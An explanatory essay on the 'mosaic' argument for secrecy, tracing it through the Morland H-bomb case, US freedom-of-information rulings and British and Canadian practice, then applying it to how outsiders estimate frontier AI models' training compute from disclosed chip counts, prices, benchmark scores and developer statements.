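While the case was under appeal, a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with closely related information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, where it had been since someone declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the case, wrote a long letter to a senator setting out similar ideas, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive*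 ran the article in its November issue, and no higher court ruled on whether the government may suppress a combination of public facts.

Morland had far less training than the Livermore physicists, but his task was much easier because he wanted to explain a principle, while they had to produce a design. He could also question people who knew the answer, and a persistent interviewer can learn which guesses to drop even from guarded replies. The case is therefore weaker evidence about public documents than it first appears, since part of his mosaic came from conversations.

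The Morland case is better evidence about timing. By March 1979 the article existed, copies had circulated, and five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs. The lawsuit delayed the article by about six months, but it also officially confirmed that Morland was close to the truth and gave other people a reason to look for the same material. Fenster (2014) argues more generally in *The Implausibility of Secrecy* that the government can delay disclosure of even its deepest secrets but often can't prevent it. Earlier secrecy might have achieved more, for example if Los Alamos had kept the report off its shelves, and the government's defeat doesn't rule that out.

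The present order partly addresses this problem. After properly declassifying and releasing information, an agency may reclassify it only if the information can be recovered without drawing undue attention to it and the head of the agency approves each document's reclassification in writing. An article that a magazine's editors already had would be hard to recover without drawing such attention.

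### What an official has to show

Anyone who invokes section 1.7(e) must make a claim that could be wrong. For the *Heron*, the claim is that the two notices together link the ship to the sonar, that neither does so alone, and that an adversary who learned of the link could do some describable harm. A reviewer can check each part, as well as whether a local newspaper has already printed the ship's name. The reviewer should also ask who is likely to make the connection. Quist's well-read expert is a sensible default for a foreign navy, but a less skilled adversary may now have an AI system to help assemble the facts.

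Naming the relationship also limits how much the official can hide. Under the order, when the secret part of a document is small, officials must put it in a separate classified addendum whenever practicable, so the planning memo could be released without the sentence about the sonar. The classification must also expire, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions. Officials may not classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

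These limits depend on how well they are enforced. Harper argues that the phrase "damage to the national security" is so vague that most classification decisions are subjective, and judges in freedom of information cases tend to defer to agencies on such questions. The panel that decides appeals within the executive branch had a backlog of more than 1,200 cases in August 2026. According to ISOO, more than half were there because an agency had missed its deadline for responding.

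Even so, falling into one of the order's eight categories is only one of the conditions for secrecy, so an official cannot classify a memo just because it concerns sonar. The categories are subject areas, some as broad as scientific matters relating to national security, and the text of the rule does not allow the common shortcut of treating everything within one as part of a single dangerous picture.

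## Mosaic claims in freedom of information cases

An official who ignores these limits may face no challenge until someone outside the government requests the document. In the United States, people usually do this under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if it refuses, the requester can sue. Because FOIA applies only to agencies, nobody can use it to request files from an AI developer. However, a safety report that a developer has given to an agency may become a record that the public can request, subject to an exemption for confidential business information.

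On paper, FOIA leaves little room for mosaic arguments, because the agency must justify each refusal and the judge decides the question afresh. Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* describes the procedures that support this. An agency must identify secret material page by page and section by section. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, a duty called segregability. It must also produce a Vaughn index, a log of the documents with a specific reason for each exemption claimed. A mosaic claim fits badly with segregability, because the agency wants to withhold a passage that it admits is harmless when read alone.

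Four grounds for refusing disclosure are relevant to mosaic claims. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as the identity of intelligence sources. Exemption 7(A) covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings, and Exemption 7(E) covers those whose release would reveal investigative techniques and risk helping people evade the law. An agency making a mosaic claim argues that one of these exemptions covers what several pieces of information reveal together, even though it doesn't cover the single piece.

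### From a spy's book to the Supreme Court

The argument entered American case law through disputes outside FOIA. In 1972 the CIA went to court to make Victor Marchetti, a former officer who was planning a book about the agency, submit his writing for review before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti*, a federal appeals court upheld the order for classified information the agency had not made public. The ruling rested mainly on a secrecy agreement Marchetti had signed, but the judges added that a detail may look trivial to an uninformed reader and matter greatly to someone who knows the context. They concluded that courts were poorly equipped to review the CIA's classification decisions.

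The mosaic metaphor comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued because they believed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their messages. To prove it, they needed the NSA to say whose messages it had collected. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit, and argued that confirming even one name would help a foreign analyst work out what the NSA could monitor. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, agreed, and compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous-looking pieces. The trial court had let part of the case continue because congressional investigators had already publicly described one of the NSA's programmes. The appeals court reversed that decision because a public description of the programme did not reveal whose messages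 it had collected.

The same court brought the idea into FOIA law in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), where the requesters wanted to know how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. According to Schulhofer, the judges acknowledged that there was no apparent way the fees could endanger national security. They still let the CIA withhold the amounts because a fee, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, might combine with other small leads to help someone identify a covert transaction.

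The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that took part in MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s that experimented with drugs and other means of controlling behaviour. The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources, whom the CIA could protect under Exemption 3. It also let the agency withhold the institutions' names, because someone who knew where the work was done might be able to identify the researchers.

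The mosaic in *Sims* is much clearer than the one in *Halperin*. In *Sims*, an institution's name could lead to a researcher's name, which the statute protects, through a short inference that anyone can check. In *Halperin*, the agency did not have to say which transaction a legal fee might expose or what the other leads were. Later courts nevertheless cited the two cases together, and agencies could rely on the authority of *Sims* for claims more like the one in *Halperin*.

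### What an affidavit has to say

*Sims* also encouraged judges to defer to agencies, although Congress had tried to limit such deference. In 1973 the Supreme Court had held that judges could not review whether the executive branch had classified a document properly. Congress gave them that power the next year, overriding President Ford's veto. It also rejected a proposal that judges should uphold any classification with a "reasonable basis". But the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that courts should give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit, its sworn written explanation. Schulhofer argues that most courts now apply the reasonable-basis test in practice.

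An agency usually wins if its affidavit describes the reasons for secrecy in reasonable detail, if those reasons are logical or plausible, and if nothing in the record contradicts them or suggests bad faith. Requesters can rarely contradict an affidavit about a document they haven't seen. A mosaic claim makes this harder, because they would also need to know what other information an adversary holds.

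Sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA financed to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The justification is that a yes or no would itself reveal a secret. Courts readily accept such responses, even though they leave the judge with no documents to inspect. In *Connell v. CIA* (2024), a lawyer for a Guantánamo detainee requested records about the CIA's control over the camp that had held his client. The D.C. Circuit let the agency refuse to say whether it had any records beyond the few it had already identified, because the court found the agency's explanation logical and plausible.

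A lawsuit by the *Washington Post* shows that independent review can lead an agency to release documents it had withheld. In 1981 the newspaper asked the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the dispute grew to 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. Seven years into the litigation, a court-appointed expert examined a sample and questioned several of the refusals. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) recounts that the department then looked again and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. The department's affidavits and index had not revealed that it was withholding published journalism.

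Perlin tested how much the quality of the government's explanation affects the outcome of a case. She collected federal decisions on Exemption 1 from 2010 onwards, taking every case she found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. She then scored the government's public affidavits and indexes from 0 to 3. She gave low scores to documents that only repeated stock phrases about "intelligence sources and methods", and high scores to those that described a concrete harm and how disclosure would cause it. She scored without looking at the outcomes and gave the government the benefit of the doubt. Ten students also scored a random set of the affidavits, and their average scores matched hers.

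| Quality of the explanation | Decisions | Withholding upheld | Undecided or sent back | Withholding rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

The government won 84 of the 106 decisions and lost outright in five. It did slightly better when it gave better explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither the secrecy level of the records nor the judges' private inspection of them had a significant effect. Perlin concludes that courts largely rubber-stamp Exemption 1 claims.

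That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. With only 21 decisions in the lowest group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study also covers every kind of Exemption 1 claim, not just mosaic claims. Perlin left out cases in which the government released more records voluntarily, and a lawsuit may have prompted some of those releases. Schulhofer, who is also critical of the courts' deference, finds that judges have forced the release of important national security information perhaps surprisingly often. But even if every withholding in the sample was justified, judges accepted 16 clearly inadequate explanations when they could have asked for better ones. An agency that expects this has little reason to check whether the mosaic it claims exists.

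### Detainees and closed hearings

According to Just Security, the government has made mosaic arguments against FOIA requests more often since the attacks of September 2001. Two of the first major rulings after the attacks, however, were about closed deportation hearings. Ten days after the attacks, the chief immigration judge ordered his colleagues to close every deportation hearing that the government designated "special interest", without considering each case individually. The government argued that terrorist groups could combine small details from open hearings, such as how someone had entered the country or what evidence had led to the arrest, to learn what investigators knew.

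Two appeals courts considered the closure order in 2002 and disagreed. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, the Sixth Circuit accepted that the danger could be real but held that the public had a constitutional right to attend, so immigration judges would have to justify each closure. It objected that the government's reasoning could justify secrecy almost anywhere. About six weeks later, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, a divided Third Circuit found no such right and upheld the blanket closure. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in the New Jersey case, which left the conflict unresolved.

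In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), civil liberties groups used FOIA to seek the names of people detained in the investigation of the September 11 attacks, the names of their lawyers, and the dates and places of their arrest and detention. The Justice Department refused under Exemption 7(A), arguing that a full list would give terrorists a composite picture of the investigation. The trial judge ordered the release of the names but let the department withhold the dates and places. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the department could withhold everything.

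Judge David Tatel dissented. He agreed that courts should defer to the government on national security but thought the majority had deferred uncritically to a vague explanation. The department had treated all the detainees as one category, although many turned out to have no connection to terrorism, and had not explained how naming those people would help anyone. It also had not stopped detainees from telling their families and lawyers where they were, so a terrorist group could probably find out which of its members had been detained. Tatel would have sent the case back so that the department could justify withholding information for each detainee or for sensibly defined groups.

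The department had a real mosaic argument. A group that knows its own members could check them against a complete list to learn whom the investigators had missed, which it couldn't learn from any single name. But this argument against releasing a complete list doesn't explain why the department couldn't name some people it had cleared and let go, provided nobody could mistake the partial list for a full one.

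The government lost its first mosaic claim under FOIA in *Gerstein v. Department of Justice* (2005). Joshua Gerstein, a reporter, wanted summary statistics on the use of section 213 of the Patriot Act, which lets investigators search a property without immediately telling the target. The department argued that adversaries could study the pattern of use and adjust their precautions. The court acknowledged that it would normally defer, but it did its own analysis, found the claim too weak and ordered the release. Knowing how often investigators use a power across a large area tells a suspect very little about whether they will use it on him.

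### Pozen's critique and the government's reply

Pozen published his article in December 2005, a few months after *Gerstein*. He wrote that agencies had made little use of the mosaic theory for years but began asserting it more aggressively after the 2001 attacks. He thought the theory was valid but saw several problems with how agencies and courts used it.

One objection to the mosaic argument was that it had no natural limit. Almost any information can become more dangerous when combined with other information, so an agency can extend the argument to whatever it would prefer to keep secret. Another objection was that nobody could refute it. As Pozen told WNYC Studios, the government says that unknown adversaries might use a piece of information in some unknown way, and a requester cannot show that they won't. Both features make the argument tempting for an agency that knows its other reasons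 for secrecy are weak. Pozen also thought the argument conflicted with the text and purpose of FOIA, according to the abstract in Free Government Information.

Pozen thought the New Jersey ruling was perhaps the most egregious example. The court had let the government close a whole class of hearings without examining any of them, and had said, paraphrasing the government, that it was unable to see the mosaic. Pozen asked why a court should be less able to see it than anyone else. He added that people combine facts whenever they learn anything, so every disclosure case is in essence a mosaic case, and agencies shouldn't get special treatment for using the metaphor. He wanted courts to defer to plausible claims but still fulfill their duty to review them, and offered *Gerstein* as a model.

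The government replies that judges lack the full context. An intelligence agency knows secret facts that give a harmless-looking item its meaning, and it has some idea of what its adversaries already know. The Justice Department's guide to Exemption 1, quoted by Perlin, describes national security officials as "uniquely positioned" to take all this into account. The argument has some merit, because if the CIA had to explain in public which covert payment a legal fee might expose, it would reveal the payment.

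FOIA lets judges inspect the disputed records in private, and they may accept secret affidavits when a public one would reveal what the agency wants to protect. This is unfair to requesters, who can't respond to affidavits they haven't read, but it lets an agency with a particular mosaic in mind describe it to an independent judge.

The reply also works only where officials can recognize the danger themselves. Schulhofer describes a ruling that let the CIA withhold all the information it held from public sources on a subject, because an official picking out the safe items might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch. If the CIA's experts can't tell which items are dangerous, they have no assessment of those items for a judge to defer to. They might still know from experience that some small fraction of such items causes harm, but then they should say roughly how large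 it is. Perlin similarly proposes requiring the government to report how probable the harm is. Such estimates would be rough, but a judge could compare an agency's past predictions with what happened.

### The intelligence budget

Courts rarely find out whether a mosaic claim was right, because a successful claim keeps the information secret. The total US intelligence budget is an exception. In 1997 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, released that year's figure, $26.6 billion, after Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists sued for it. The next year he released a second total, $26.7 billion. When Aftergood asked for the 1999 figure, Tenet refused, arguing that another total would give adversaries too much information about trends. In *Aftergood v. CIA* (1999), a federal judge accepted his argument and let the CIA withhold the number.

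The claim was fairly specific for a mosaic claim. While one total reveals the scale of spending, a series also shows whether the government has stepped up its efforts, and a foreign analyst might connect a sudden rise with a new programme or crisis. A later claim was much harder to believe. In 2005, in another case that Aftergood brought, a court let the CIA withhold its total budget for 1947. Schulhofer counts this among the "exceptionally far-fetched" mosaic claims that judges have accepted.

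Congress ended the dispute over current totals in 2007 by requiring the director of national intelligence to publish the total national intelligence budget after each financial year. The first figure under the law was $43.5 billion. Adversaries have since received nearly two decades of the trend information that Tenet wanted to keep from them, and no official appears to have publicly identified any damage from it. The law lets the president withhold the figure on national security grounds, but the government has published it every year.

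This is reasonable evidence that the 1999 prediction was wrong, or that the harm was too small to matter. It isn't conclusive, because a foreign government that drew a useful inference from the totals would be unlikely to announce it. It is also weak evidence about more detailed figures. In 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of a leaked budget that divided the spending among agencies and programmes. A reader could learn far more from those amounts than from their sum, partly because many different sets of amounts could add up to the same total.

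### The FBI's search slips

Between 2016 and 2020, Judge Randolph Moss of the federal district court in Washington issued seven rulings in a lawsuit that tested how broadly an agency can apply a mosaic claim. Ryan Shapiro, whom Lawfare described as an MIT doctoral student, had sent the FBI many requests about its domestic terrorism investigations. Together with a journalist and two organisations, he then requested the paperwork the FBI had created while answering nearly a hundred earlier requests. This included processing notes and search slips, which list the files an employee found.

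In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Moss explained why requests for search slips posed a real difficulty for the FBI. FOIA allows the bureau to treat a few especially sensitive records, such as those on confidential informants, as if they did not exist. If a gang leader asks for all files on a member he suspects of informing, the FBI can reply that it has no records. But if he then asks for the search slip from that request, he knows the slip exists. Releasing it could expose the informant, and so could withholding it, because the FBI would have no reason to withhold a slip that showed an empty search.

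The bureau responded by withholding every search slip and processing note from the past 25 years that related to a request for investigative files. An official swore that this was the only way to protect the secret records. Yet in the latest year, the whole Justice Department had used its power to treat records as nonexistent in only 145 of more than 60,000 requests (0.23%).

In January 2016 Moss rejected the policy. He did not doubt that the problem was serious, but he found nothing in FOIA that let an agency withhold unprotected records to disguise protected ones. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2016), he refused to create a doctrine similar to the Glomar and mosaic doctrines but "far more expansive in scope". Under that doctrine, the FBI would have withheld hundreds of unprotected records for every one that might let someone infer a secret.

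Moss wrote that the FBI wanted to "amass a haystack in which to hide" the sensitive slips. Each piece of a mosaic adds something to the picture, but the ordinary slips added nothing, and the FBI wanted to withhold them only to hide the sensitive ones. This can work, since a refusal reveals less when the agency refuses everybody. But it also keeps a great many harmless records from the public, and the reasoning sets no limit on how many an agency may withhold.

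A narrower policy also turned out to be possible. In May 2015, about eight months before the ruling, the FBI had quietly replaced the original policy with one that covered only slips from requests it had answered with "no records" or by refusing to confirm or deny anything. In December 2015 Moss asked the government's lawyer whether the FBI had considered anything narrower, and the lawyer said he didn't know.

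### Forty-two requests

After the 2016 ruling, the FBI narrowed its claim again. It now claimed Exemption 7(E) only for the search slips from 42 of Shapiro's 58 earlier requests, those to which it had replied that it had no records. It argued that the slips were part of a larger mosaic that showed which groups it was investigating and how it set its priorities, and that violent animal rights extremists could use this information to avoid detection. It conceded that no single slip would reveal an investigative technique, and it did not claim that all the slips together would do so without other information.

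Moss accepted this in March 2017. He acknowledged that in principle the mosaic theory has "little or no limit", because almost anything a law enforcement agency does could be a tiny piece of some picture. But the FBI had now described the other pieces. Shapiro was pursuing 81 requests in a separate lawsuit, about 64 connected people, organisations, incidents and publications, and had filed another 260 on animal rights extremism. Together, the requests covered hundreds of thousands of pages on a single subject. Moss noted that the analysis would be the same for any requester, because it depended on how much related information was becoming public.

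The narrower claim was limited to a list of requests, one subject and an identifiable body of related records, and a judge could check those limits. The ruling was still generous to the FBI, which had to show only how the release might logically create a risk of circumvention. Moss said the FBI had not identified the technique at risk with "crystal clarity", and part of its explanation was in affidavits that the plaintiffs never saw.

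A dispute about file numbers tested how low that standard was. An FBI file number such as 91B-BA-124576 encodes the type of crime (here, a kind of bank burglary), the field office (Baltimore) and the individual case. The FBI argued that someone who collected enough of these numbers could draw a "heat map" of where it investigated which crimes, and then commit crimes where it was paying less attention. Moss agreed that this was possible in theory but wanted to know how old the investigations were, because a map of decades-old priorities might help nobody. At least one investigation, into the murder of Hyram Kitchen, had closed more than 25 years earlier.

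The FBI never gave Judge Moss the answer, although he offered to receive it in private. In December 2020, he issued his seventh opinion in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. By then the FBI had filed 15 affidavits. In the recent ones, it listed the factors it considered when withholding file numbers but did not explain how any of them applied to the numbers in this case. Moss ordered it to release the file numbers on 36 pages. Five months earlier, another judge of the same court had accepted what appeared to be identical language in Shapiro's other lawsuit, so the outcome of a mosaic claim can depend heavily on which judge hears it.

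For five other pages, Moss let the FBI withhold the numbers under Exemption 3 because they included codes for intelligence sources or methods. The plaintiffs objected that a code such as 950 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what it stands for. Moss replied that when a secret depends on several pieces, the government may protect each of them. Hiding the key to the codes would be enough if the key stayed secret, but keys can leak, and people can guess them from context. Withholding the codes as well is reasonable when the public loses only a few digits, but harder to justify when it loses a whole category of records.

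The same opinion describes a mosaic that the FBI created by accident when it released two versions of the same search slips with different redactions. Nineteen file numbers were redacted only in Version A and four only in Version B, so anyone who compared the two could read all 23. An agency that redacts one document twice, or gives it to two reviewers, has to compare the results before releasing either.

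### Operation Mosaic

Shapiro also asked the FBI for its files on "Operation Mosaic", a test that FBI director William Webster had mentioned in a 1982 article about how requesters could combine released records with other releases or their own knowledge. The FBI told him it had no records matching his request. He sued and lost in the district court.

In December 2019, the D.C. Circuit reversed much of that ruling in *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* because the FBI had not explained itself well enough. Shapiro had obtained the search slip from his own request, and it listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive. The FBI said that on further review the files were either irrelevant or destroyed, but it did not explain how it had decided this or, for some files, say which of the two applied.

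A search for the phrase "Operation Mosaic" had also found three files that the FBI dismissed because they were about counterintelligence and organised crime. Shapiro pointed out that Webster's article had named those two programmes as perhaps the most affected by the mosaic effect. The court agreed that the FBI had to give him a fuller explanation.

The judges ruled on whether the FBI had searched properly, not on whether mosaic claims are sound. But Shapiro's own case was a small mosaic. The search slip looked like routine paperwork until he compared it with the FBI's reply, and the old article made the dismissal of the three files look doubtful. The judges observed that the FBI might have been entitled to withhold the slip. Without it, Shapiro would not have had his best evidence that relevant files existed. People who hold an agency to account also combine fragments, so a rule that protects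 every fragment obstructs them as well as adversaries.

### Britain and Canada

Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK Freedom of Information Act, treats mosaic arguments as an ordinary part of assessing harm. Under the Commissioner's guidance, a public authority may consider what would happen if someone combined the requested information with material that is already public or that particular people already know. The guidance distinguishes this from the "precedent effect", the worry that granting one request will make it harder to refuse similar ones later. For the national security exemption, the authority must also weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure, so it may have to release the information even if its mosaic argument is sound. Exemption 1 of the American law has no such balancing test.

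Canada's Federal Court considered the mosaic argument in a criminal case, *Canada (Attorney General) v. Khawaja* (2007). Momin Khawaja was awaiting trial on terrorism charges, and the government wanted to withhold parts of the documents it owed to his defence. Justice Richard Mosley accepted that the mosaic effect exists but held that it will not usually be enough by itself to justify withholding an apparently innocuous piece of information. He said the government must also explain why that particular piece should stay secret. The FBI arguably met that standard for Shapiro's 42 requests, where it identified the related records. It could not have met it for 25 years of search slips, most of which would not have helped anyone piece together sensitive information.

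## What outsiders can infer about a frontier model from public facts

Justice Mosley wanted to know why one particular piece of information should stay secret. For training compute, that question often has a numerical answer. The developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the total, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying a few quantities, and they can calculate how much knowing each quantity narrows the estimate. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of notable models, and its *Estimation* explains how staff fill in figures that developers leave out.

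### Counting chips and counting operations

One way to estimate a model's training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI built in 2020, to show how training compute can be estimated. OpenAI supplied only the chip-time, mentioning in a blog post that training had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an Nvidia chip). Epoch AI assumed that a large company training a model in 2020 would use 16-bit numbers, looked up the V100's speed for that format, and guessed that the chips ran at 30% of that speed. Multiplying these figures gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

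The other method counts the arithmetic operations directly. For the language models in common use, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes four more, for a total of six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the analyst counts only that fraction. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

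Both formulas work well when the inputs are known. Meta published the inputs for its open model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the total Meta reported. Applying the hardware method to Meta's 30.8 million chip-hours, with an assumed utilisation of 40%, gives about 4.4 × 10^25. Nearly all of the error in estimates for closed models comes from the inputs.

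### What each disclosure adds

Suppose Larch trains its next model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 6 × 10^25 operations.

An outsider estimating Larch's training compute knows which chip it uses but has to guess the number of chips, their utilisation and the number of days. Suppose each guess is right on average but uncertain by a factor of 2, so that the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half the guess and double it. If the three errors are independent, their variances add on a log scale, and the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. Larch then discloses the three figures one at a time, and each matches the guess.

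| Figures disclosed | Uncertainty in the total | Two-thirds range (× 10^25) | Chance that the total exceeds 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 3.3 | 1.9 to 21 | 35% |
| 1 | factor of 2.7 | 2.3 to 17 | 31% |
| 2 | factor of 2 | 3.1 to 12 | 25% |
| 3 | none | 6.2 | 0% |

On a log scale, the first figure disclosed removes 18% of the original spread, the second 24% and the third 58%, whatever order they come in. The three figures are complements for anyone estimating the total, because each is more informative once the others are known. The last column matters because California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The first two figures reveal little about whether Larch exceeds that threshold.

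The pattern partly depends on how one measures uncertainty. Each disclosure removes exactly a third of the original variance, which is the square of the spread. But a rival or regulator who has to act on the estimate cares about the range of plausible totals, and the last disclosure narrows that range the most.

The example also treats the three figures as equally uncertain, which is unrealistic. If utilisation is nearly always between 30% and 50%, an outsider can guess it to within a factor of about 1.3. Disclosing utilisation would then reduce the uncertainty in the total only from a factor of 2.8 to 2.7, while disclosing the number of chips would reduce it to 2.1. A developer that wanted to hide its total would therefore do better to hide the number of chips than the utilisation.

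Outsiders can also estimate a missing figure from past trends. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* found that in a typical year the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69, chip speed by 1.41 and training time by 1.53. Anyone who knows Larch's figures for last year can apply these rates to get a starting estimate for this year.

Withholding a figure also achieves less if outsiders can estimate training compute another way. Suppose an outsider has one estimate from hardware and another from parameters and tokens, each uncertain by a factor of 3.3, with unrelated errors. Averaging them on a log scale reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 2.3. The hardware estimate requires both chip count and training time, but an outsider can use either estimate without the other. Larch would therefore gain nothing by hiding its chip count if it also published its parameter and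 token counts.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. It is 90% sure that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. By that standard, the estimate for Larch starts out as "likely", with a factor of about 7, and is close to "confident" once only one figure is missing. Epoch AI rates its figure for GPT-4 as speculative because it had only second-hand reports of the training time and hardware. A factor of 31 in either direction covers a nearly thousandfold range, so outsiders can infer little more from the estimate than that GPT-4 was a very large model for its time.

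### Speed, prices and benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither hardware nor model size, analysts look for clues in the product, such as its speed. To produce a token, the chips running a model have to read all its active parameters from memory. Suppose Larch's model runs on eight chips that can together read 32 trillion bytes a second, and a customer receives 100 tokens a second. The chips can then read at most 320 billion bytes per token, so at one byte per parameter the model has no more than 320 billion active parameters.

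That limit depends on guesses about the number of chips and the bytes per parameter. It doubles if the guessed number of chips doubles or the guessed bytes per parameter are halved. The limit can also be wrong if a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, a common technique that produces more tokens each time the memory is read.

A model's price is weaker evidence of its size. A model with fewer active parameters costs less to run, so a low price suggests a small model, but it could also mean that the company has efficient chips or is willing to lose money to win customers.

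Epoch AI also estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curve to estimate a closed model's compute from its score, and combines the estimates from many benchmarks. It checks the results by leaving out some scores and seeing whether the estimates hold up. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

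This method fails when a developer has become more efficient without telling anyone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same capabilities. If Larch found a way to reach a given score with a third of the usual compute, the curve would overestimate its compute threefold. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by comparing models with similar efficiency, but outsiders don't know how efficient the newest closed models are.

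Scores can also rise through the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. In each case, an outsider who inferred a bigger pretraining run from a higher score would have been wrong.

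### When developers disclosed the truth

In early December 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to check their estimates. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's pretraining loss over time and proposed that developers use it to set limits on their progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

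Kaplan didn't say which models fall below his figure, so his statement can't settle whether a guess about any particular model was wrong. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that the statement probably covered Opus 4.5 to 4.8 but was consistent with larger totals for Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable.

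Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4.x with 3 × 10^26 operations. If he is right about which models Kaplan meant, his guess was at least three times too high. Part of the gap may come from a difference in units, because he had assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which most chips perform about twice as fast as 16-bit.

His revision shows how one disclosed limit can change several other estimates. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which comes to 3 × 10^26 operations. To get below 10^26, he reduced these to 450 billion and 60, or about 7 × 10^25. But a smaller model is cheaper to run, and at Anthropic's prices that would have implied a higher profit margin than he thought plausible. He therefore also lowered his estimate of how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips when serving customers, from 60–70% to perhaps 40%. The new figures are consistent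 with each other, but so are many other combinations, and Anthropic has not confirmed any of these figures.

Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, after he published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. According to a correction that Willison (2025) reposted, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

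The cost narrows the estimate much more than the denial, which only puts it below 10^26 operations. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, and an hour on a chip like those in the Larch example costs $2, that buys 10 to 25 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, this is 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The calculation is rough, since Anthropic may pay less for its chips and the cost may include more than the final run, but it needs only a public rental price and some multiplication.

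Averaging improved the estimate for Larch because the errors were independent, but Kaplan's remark that public estimates had *typically* been too high suggests that analysts may often make the same error. If most analysts assume that a stronger model must have used more compute, they will all overestimate compute whenever a developer becomes more efficient. Averaging their estimates won't correct this, so agreement among outside estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

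Outsiders could infer more from the loss curve. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, the last three points on the curve were unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. One reader, Nesov, thought the loss of Opus 5.5 suggested a more efficient pretraining method, and that the strongest unreleased model might be the first of Fable's size to benefit from it.

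That is roughly what a competitor would want to know, and Anthropic chose to publish the data behind it. But the curve doesn't show what the more efficient method is. Comparing it with OpenAI's curve is also risky because the two companies measure loss on different text, as Radar Digital notes.

### Learning that something works

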